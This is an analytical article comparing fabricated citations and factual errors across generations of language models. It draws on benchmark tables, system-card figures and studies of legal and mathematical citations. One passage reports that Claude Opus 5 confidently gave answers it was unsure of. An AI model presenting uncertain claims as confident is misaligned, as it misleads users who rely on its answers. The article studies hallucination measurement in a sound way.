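GPT-5.4 may have done worse than that on conversations picked for their errors, but the literal reading would then imply an oddly large increase in claims per answer. Suppose GPT-5.4 made ten claims per answer and got 75% of them right. On that reading, GPT-5.5 would get 92% right. If errors were independent, GPT-5.5 would have to make about 31 claims per answer for the share of answers with an error to fall by only 3%.

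The figure is easier to believe if it means 23% fewer errors per claim. The table below shows an example with starting values of ten claims and a 5% error rate, which are assumptions, not OpenAI's measurements.

| | Older model (assumed) | Newer model (implied) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim-level error rate | 5% | 3.85% |
| Answers with at least one error | 40.1% | 38.9% |
| Claims per answer | 10 | 12.6 |
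| Wrong claims per answer | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Correct claims per answer | 9.5 | 12.1 |

If 5% of an older model's claims are wrong and errors are independent, an answer with ten claims has a 40.1% chance of containing at least one error. Suppose a newer model's error rate per claim is 23% lower, at 3.85%, and its answers are 3% less likely to contain an error, at 38.9%. Its answers would then have about 12.6 claims each, with about 27% more correct claims than the older model's and almost as many wrong ones.

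The result changes little with the assumed error rate, since starting rates from 1% to 20% imply between 12.0 and 12.6 claims. If "3% less often" means three percentage points, the example gives 11.8 claims. Clustered errors would change these estimates, but an increase of roughly a fifth to a quarter in the number of claims would be enough to explain OpenAI's two figures.

The test may favour GPT-5.5 because it uses conversations in which earlier models made mistakes. A new model that fails on different questions would look better here than in ordinary use. In a separate evaluation with prompts typical of ChatGPT use, OpenAI found signs that GPT-5.5 fabricated facts more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI suspects that removing identifying details caused false alarms, possibly more for one model than the other, and planned to investigate further.

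### Open models that cite more

Son, Yi and colleagues (2026) counted citations directly in *RESEARCHMATH-14K*. They assembled 14,056 research-level mathematics problems as training data and, in an appendix, compared four older open models with their successors. Each model worked on 90 of the problems without internet access.

A small language model picked out every mention of a paper, book or website in the models' reasoning traces, the working a model writes out as it tackles a problem. A second program searched the web for each source and labelled the mention fake if the source did not seem to exist. The share of mentions labelled fake estimates the rate of fabricated citations. It doesn't measure whether real sources supported the mathematics.

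| Older → newer model | Mentions per trace | Fake mentions per trace | Fake share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 → V4-Pro | 4.9 → 57.8 | 0.5 → 11.6 | 10.2% → 20.1% |
| Kimi K2 → K2.6 | 1.9 → 60.0 | 0.1 → 8.3 | 5.3% → 13.8% |
| Qwen3 30B → Qwen3.5 35B | 6.5 → 36.7 | 1.4 → 7.7 | 21.5% → 21.0% |
| Qwen3 235B → Qwen3.5 397B | 20.3 → 32.7 | 4.5 → 4.8 | 22.2% → 14.7% |

The fake share rose in two pairs, stayed about the same in one and fell in one, but the number of fake mentions rose in all four. The effect of volume is clearest in the smaller Qwen pair, where the fake share barely changed but the newer model produced more than five times as many fake mentions because it mentioned more than five times as many sources.

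In the larger Qwen pair, the newer model mentioned 61% more sources, but the share that were fake was a third lower. Fake mentions therefore rose only from 4.5 to 4.8, an increase small enough to be chance, so the evidence for rising exposure to fake sources is strong in three of the four pairs.

The newer models as a group fabricate at a higher or lower rate than the older ones depending on how the results are combined. Averaging the four fake shares gives 14.8% for the older models and 17.4% for the newer ones. Pooling all the mentions gives 19.3% for the older models and 17.3% for the newer ones. The older Qwen3 235B had the highest fake share and made most of its group's mentions, so it raises the pooled rate for the older models.

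These counts come from reasoning traces, although Son and colleagues describe them as what a user encounters per response. Someone who reads only the final answer may see far fewer references. The same paper can also appear many times in a long trace, and the totals appear to count every mention, so the number of distinct fabricated works could have grown less than the table suggests. As with other existence checks, some sources counted as fake may be real but hard to find online.

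The mathematics problems did not ask for sources, so these models were citing without being asked. This does not conflict with Naser's finding in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* that ten models gave no citations in the control condition, because the instructions for that condition told them not to cite papers, authors or references. That result shows that the models followed the instructions, but not what they would have done if the prompt had neither requested nor forbidden citations.

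The difference between older and newer models also depended on the kind of question. Son and colleagues searched the traces for words such as "paper", "journal" and "textbook". On the ResearchMath problems, the share of traces with such a word was 30 to 80 percentage points higher in the newer models. The increase was similar on two other sets of research-level problems and smaller on a set of difficult exam questions. It was close to zero on high-school competition problems, so a test that used only those would not have shown the change.

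Son and colleagues reduced fabrication in one of the older models, Qwen3 30B, by changing the prompt. They gave it 500 problems with and without an instruction to attempt the original problem and state which steps remained unresolved. With the instruction, the share of responses with a fabricated citation fell from 38% to 7%, as judged by a Claude model. The share that made no real attempt, for example by only surveying known results, fell from 22% to zero. The older model often seems to have cited papers instead of doing the mathematics, so telling it to attempt the problem may have helped more than a warning about citations would have. Son and colleagues did not report the same comparison for the newer models.

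### Legal documents from eight versions of ChatGPT

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports citation rates for eight models, each of which was the default for free ChatGPT users at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. The researchers collected real court filings that contained AI-generated errors, worked out what prompts could have produced them, and gave 92 such prompts to the models. One prompt asked for an objection to a judge's recommendation to deny a fee waiver and told the model to cite relevant cases.

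The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers looked up in two legal databases. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name did not match the volume and page given. The rate therefore includes some real cases with wrong details, but not correctly cited cases that do not support the argument.

| Model | Hallucinated citations |
|---|---|
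| GPT-3.5 versions | About 25% |
| Best GPT-4o version, mid-2024 | 1.23% |
| GPT-5.1, late 2025 | 6.57% |

GPT-5.1 did much better than GPT-3.5 but worse than the GPT-4o release of August 2024, and the difference was statistically significant. Because the August release was the best of several earlier models, it may have done well partly by luck, in which case the comparison overstates the decline. The result is still good evidence that progress was not steady.

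Newer models also put more citations in each document. The average across all eight models was about 11. A document with that many citations would average 0.14 hallucinated citations at the GPT-4o rate and 0.72 at the GPT-5.1 rate. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one would be 13% and 53%, respectively. The real gap between the two models is probably wider, since this calculation assumes the same number of citations for both.

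One GPT-4o version also cited less famous cases than GPT-3.5 did. Half of the cases GPT-3.5 cited had more than 500 citations from other sources, so they were mostly landmarks that a lawyer would recognise. The median for the GPT-4o version was 105. Liu and colleagues point out that less famous cases may suit a particular argument better but take longer to verify. A newer model can therefore create more checking work even if every case it cites is real.

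### More reasoning in the same model

Two generations of a model differ in many ways, including training data, size and style. Fan and colleagues made a more controlled comparison on the legal questions in *HALLUHARD* by changing only the *reasoning effort*, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. They counted both reference and content failures. The last column is calculated from the others.

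| Model and effort | Claims counted | Distinct references | Failure rate | Failed claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, low | 1,184 | 734 | 46.2% | 547 |
| Opus 4.5, medium | 1,389 | 895 | 44.7% | 621 |
| Opus 4.5, high | 1,454 | 1,073 | 44.8% | 651 |
| GPT-5.2, none | 1,267 | 647 | 46.4% | 588 |
| GPT-5.2, low | 1,449 | 798 | 28.8% | 417 |
| GPT-5.2, medium | 1,472 | 882 | 33.5% | 493 |
| GPT-5.2, high | 1,477 | 920 | 25.7% | 380 |

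From low to high effort, Opus 4.5's failure rate stayed near 45%, but the number of claims counted rose by 23% and the number of failed claims rose by 19%. Reporting only the rate would hide the increase in failed claims that readers encounter.

GPT-5.2 also made more claims at higher reasoning effort, but its failure rate fell enough that it had 35% fewer failed claims at high effort than with no reasoning. Most of the improvement came from turning reasoning on. Beyond the low setting, the failure rate rose and then fell, by amounts that could be mostly noise.

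These counts understate how much the answers grew, because *HALLUHARD* checks at most five claims per answer. The measured growth comes only from answers that originally had fewer than five claims. At high effort, both models were already within about 3% of the limit of 1,500 claims. Opus 4.5's claims also cited 46% more distinct references, which suggests that the answers changed more than the claim counts show.

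### Pairs that don't fit the pattern

Newer models do not always make more claims at a similar error rate, as several pairs of models show. If they did, exposure to errors would rise with every release. The last two columns give totals for the first two pairs and averages per answer, calculated from OpenAI's chart, for the last two.

| Older → newer model | What the rate measures | Rate | References or claims | Bad ones |
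|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini → GPT-5-mini | References that fail a database match | 45.3% → 11.4% | 7,824 → 3,555 | 3,542 → 406 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 → 4.5 | References that fail a database match | 48.8% → 56.8% | 7,745 → 6,834 | 3,781 → 3,885 |
| o3 → GPT-5 thinking | Wrong claims in ChatGPT answers | 12.7% → 4.5% | 8.8 → 7.5 | 1.1 → 0.3 |
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 main | Wrong claims in ChatGPT answers | 12.9% → 9.6% | 7.8 → 6.5 | 1.0 → 0.6 |

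All four newer models wrote fewer references or claims than their predecessors. Three also had lower error rates, and both changes reduced the number of bad references or claims they produced. Haiku 4.5's error rate was so much higher than its predecessor's that it produced slightly more bad references despite writing fewer in total.

The GPT and Haiku pairs both come from Naser's audit, whose strict cut-off for a match is 80. With a cut-off of 65, the GPT rate still fell, from 16.7% to 9.3%, and the Haiku rate still rose, from 19.2% to 22.8%.

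But the GPT improvement may not mean that the newer model remembers references better. Some of Naser's prompts asked models to recall papers, while others asked them to choose five from a list. The study's totals imply that each model answered 606 list prompts, which should have produced about 3,030 references. GPT-5-mini gave 3,555 references in all, so it may have recalled only about 500 papers, compared with about 4,800 for GPT-4o-mini.

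If every reference chosen from a list passed the check, about 77% of GPT-5-mini's recalled references failed, compared with 74% for GPT-4o-mini. The newer model would then be no better at recall, and most of the three-quarters drop in the overall failure rate would come from recalling fewer papers. The assumption can't hold exactly for every model, because the same calculation gives Haiku 4.5 more failed references than recalled ones. Naser suggests that GPT-5-mini cites only when it is confident. Separate failure rates for the two kinds of prompt would help settle the question.

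GPT-5-mini's users would have seen 89% fewer bad references over the whole study, but it is less clear whether they would also have found enough real papers.

**GPT-5 in ordinary use.** The other two pairs come from ChatGPT prompts that OpenAI considered representative of real conversations, with web browsing on. OpenAI reports that the share of responses with a major error fell by 78% from o3 to GPT-5 thinking and by 44% from GPT-4o to GPT-5 main, larger drops than in the claim-level rate. This pattern is the reverse of the GPT-5.5 result and is expected when a newer model makes fewer claims. A shift from major to minor errors could also contribute, because the response-level rate counts only major errors.

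The newer models also made slightly fewer correct claims. OpenAI's chart shows that the number per response fell from 7.7 to 7.2 with GPT-5 thinking and from 6.8 to 5.9 with the main model. For GPT-5 thinking, the loss was small compared with the drop in errors.

The judge was a language model with web access, and people who checked its verdicts agreed with it on 75% of claims. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the judge tended to catch errors the people had missed. The exact rates are uncertain, but mistakes by the judge are unlikely to explain a fall of nearly two thirds unless they affected the two models very differently.

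On *HALLUHARD*, the average failure rate fell from 71.8% for GPT-5 to 58.8% for GPT-5.2, both without extended reasoning or search. The rate fell in all four fields, with the largest drop in medicine, from 92.8% to 72.7%. With reasoning on, the average fell from 64.8% to 53.8%.

Because of the cap on claims, it is unclear whether GPT-5.2's answers contained fewer errors in total. Across the three fields scored claim by claim, the average error rate without reasoning fell from 78.9% to 66.2%, so GPT-5.2 would have to make about 19% more claims to produce as many errors as the older model. The effort results suggest that an increase this large is plausible when a model's settings change, but the study did not measure it for this pair.

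**GPT-5.1 in between.** Progress also looks uneven in figures that the news site Aigazine attributes to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2.

| Model | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on both measures, and GPT-5.2 did better than either. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the claim-level rate fell by nearly half and the response-level rate by about a third. OpenAI reported a similar but larger gap between the two declines for GPT-5.5.

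The table also shows why rates from different tests can't be combined into a trend. In August 2025, OpenAI reported errors in 4.5% of GPT-5 thinking's claims and 4.8% of its responses. Aigazine's figures for the same model are 1.1% and 7.3%, so the prompts or the scoring must have changed. Comparing the GPT-5 claim rate from the first test with the GPT-5.2 rate from the second would suggest that wrong claims fell by 82%, but the second test alone shows a fall of 27%.

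The newest OpenAI models in these comparisons date from spring 2026. The company has since moved to a new generation, which it describes in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), so the balance between claim counts and error rates may have shifted again.

### Do longer answers explain the extra errors?

OpenAI says that GPT-5.5 makes more claims, which suggests longer answers. OpenAI reports average answer lengths for its health tests, which use different questions from the factuality test. The table shows these lengths, in characters, for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Instant, a faster version described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026).

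| Health test | GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.3 Instant → GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 2,275 → 2,313 (+2%) | 1,724 → 1,922 (+11%) |
| HealthBench Hard | 2,161 → 2,289 (+6%) | 1,693 → 1,794 (+6%) |
| HealthBench Consensus | 2,238 → 2,259 (+1%) | 1,717 → 1,919 (+12%) |
| HealthBench Professional | 3,308 → 3,818 (+15%) | 2,285 → 2,775 (+21%) |

GPT-5.5's answers were longer by 6% or less on three of the four tests. If the number of claims rose by 20% or more in the flagged conversations, either GPT-5.5 gave longer answers to those questions or it made more claims in answers of the same length. Length in characters is therefore a poor substitute for a count of claims.

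Longer answers can come with better accuracy. GPT-5.5 Instant gave longer health answers than its predecessor on every test, yet OpenAI reports significant improvements in factuality on three sets of difficult prompts: typical fact-heavy conversations, conversations that users had flagged, and medical, legal and financial questions. The improvement was greatest on the last set.

Answers have also not grown steadily longer. On HealthBench, the average length rose from 2,904 characters for GPT-5 to 4,222 for GPT-5.1, then fell to 2,645 for GPT-5.2 and 2,275 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.1, which wrote the longest answers, also had the highest error rates in Aigazine's figures. That fits the idea that a model runs out of facts it can reliably recall as it writes more, which an earlier experiment with biographies written by GPT-4o supported. But the pattern covers only three models on two unrelated tests,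 so it is weak evidence about the cause.

Longer responses can contain more errors even when the error rate per claim stays the same, as may be the case for Opus 4.5 at high effort. Length could explain a higher share of fabricated citations, such as DeepSeek's rise from 10.2% to 20.1%, only if the later or additional citations were less reliable than the others.

### Do newer models attempt harder claims?

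A newer model may cite more obscure works or answer questions that an older one would have avoided, and these harder cases can hide an improvement.

Naser's model pairs are consistent with this. The median citation count of verified references fell from 743 for Haiku 3.5 to 362 for Haiku 4.5, and the failure rate rose. In the GPT pair, the median rose from 743 to 1,036, and the failure rate fell. The causation could also be reversed, because a model with a weaker memory of the literature might reproduce both famous and obscure papers less reliably. The choice of references from supplied lists further complicates the GPT comparison.

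The legal experiment is evidence against the idea that models hallucinate citations mainly because the cases are obscure. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases and still had a hallucination rate of about 25%. GPT-4o releases had both the least famous cases and the lowest hallucination rate, which was about a twentieth of GPT-3.5's. GPT-4o had presumably learned more cases, so it could cite less famous ones without inventing them.

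These medians cover only cases or papers that exist, since an invented work has no citations. They cannot show how obscure the real source was that the model was trying to recall when it invented one. A better test would be to ask an older and a newer model for works whose obscurity is known, then compare their error rates at each level of obscurity.

A model can also make harder claims by answering when it should express doubt. Anthropic reported "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Such answers would add claims that are more likely than average to be wrong. This does not show that Opus 5 did so more than earlier Claude models, or that the behavior affected citations.

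### Training with search, then testing without it

Son and colleagues suggest another reason why newer open models fabricate more citations. Developers increasingly train models to use search tools and reward them for supporting claims with sources they have found. A model trained this way may learn to mention papers and web pages in its answers. Without a search tool, it may invent the sources it would normally have looked up.

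Search training would explain why citations increased in three separate model families, and why they increased most on research questions, for which a model trained to search would usually consult the literature. It would also explain why a model can produce more fake sources even as it gets better at mathematics. Son and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis because their study does not separate the effect of search training from the effects of changes in model size, training data or other training methods.

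Results from other developers suggest that this habit can be avoided. OpenAI trained the GPT-5 models both to browse effectively and to make fewer factual errors when relying on their internal knowledge. GPT-5 thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3 in long answers to fact-seeking questions, with browsing on or off. The improvement was much smaller on SimpleQA's short questions without web access, where the share of wrong answers fell from 46% to 40%. These tests check facts rather than citations, so GPT-5 could still invent sources for facts it gets right.

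GPT-5-mini is a more direct counterexample. When Naser tested it without search, it gave fewer than half as many references as GPT-4o-mini. If a habit of citing had carried over from search training, it should have given more. GPT-5-mini's developers may have trained it differently from the open models, or it may have declined requests that other models tried to fulfil.

The hypothesis probably has little to do with the GPT-5.5 result, since ChatGPT normally has browsing available. It matters most to people who run open models on their own computers or call a model through an API without turning search on. For them, a model trained to cite what it finds may be riskier than its scores with search suggest.

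A direct test would compare one model just before and just after its search training, using the same research questions with the search tool on and off. If Son and colleagues are right, the later version should cite more in both conditions but fabricate more only when the tool is off. Developers save intermediate versions of their models during training, so they could run this experiment without training a new model.
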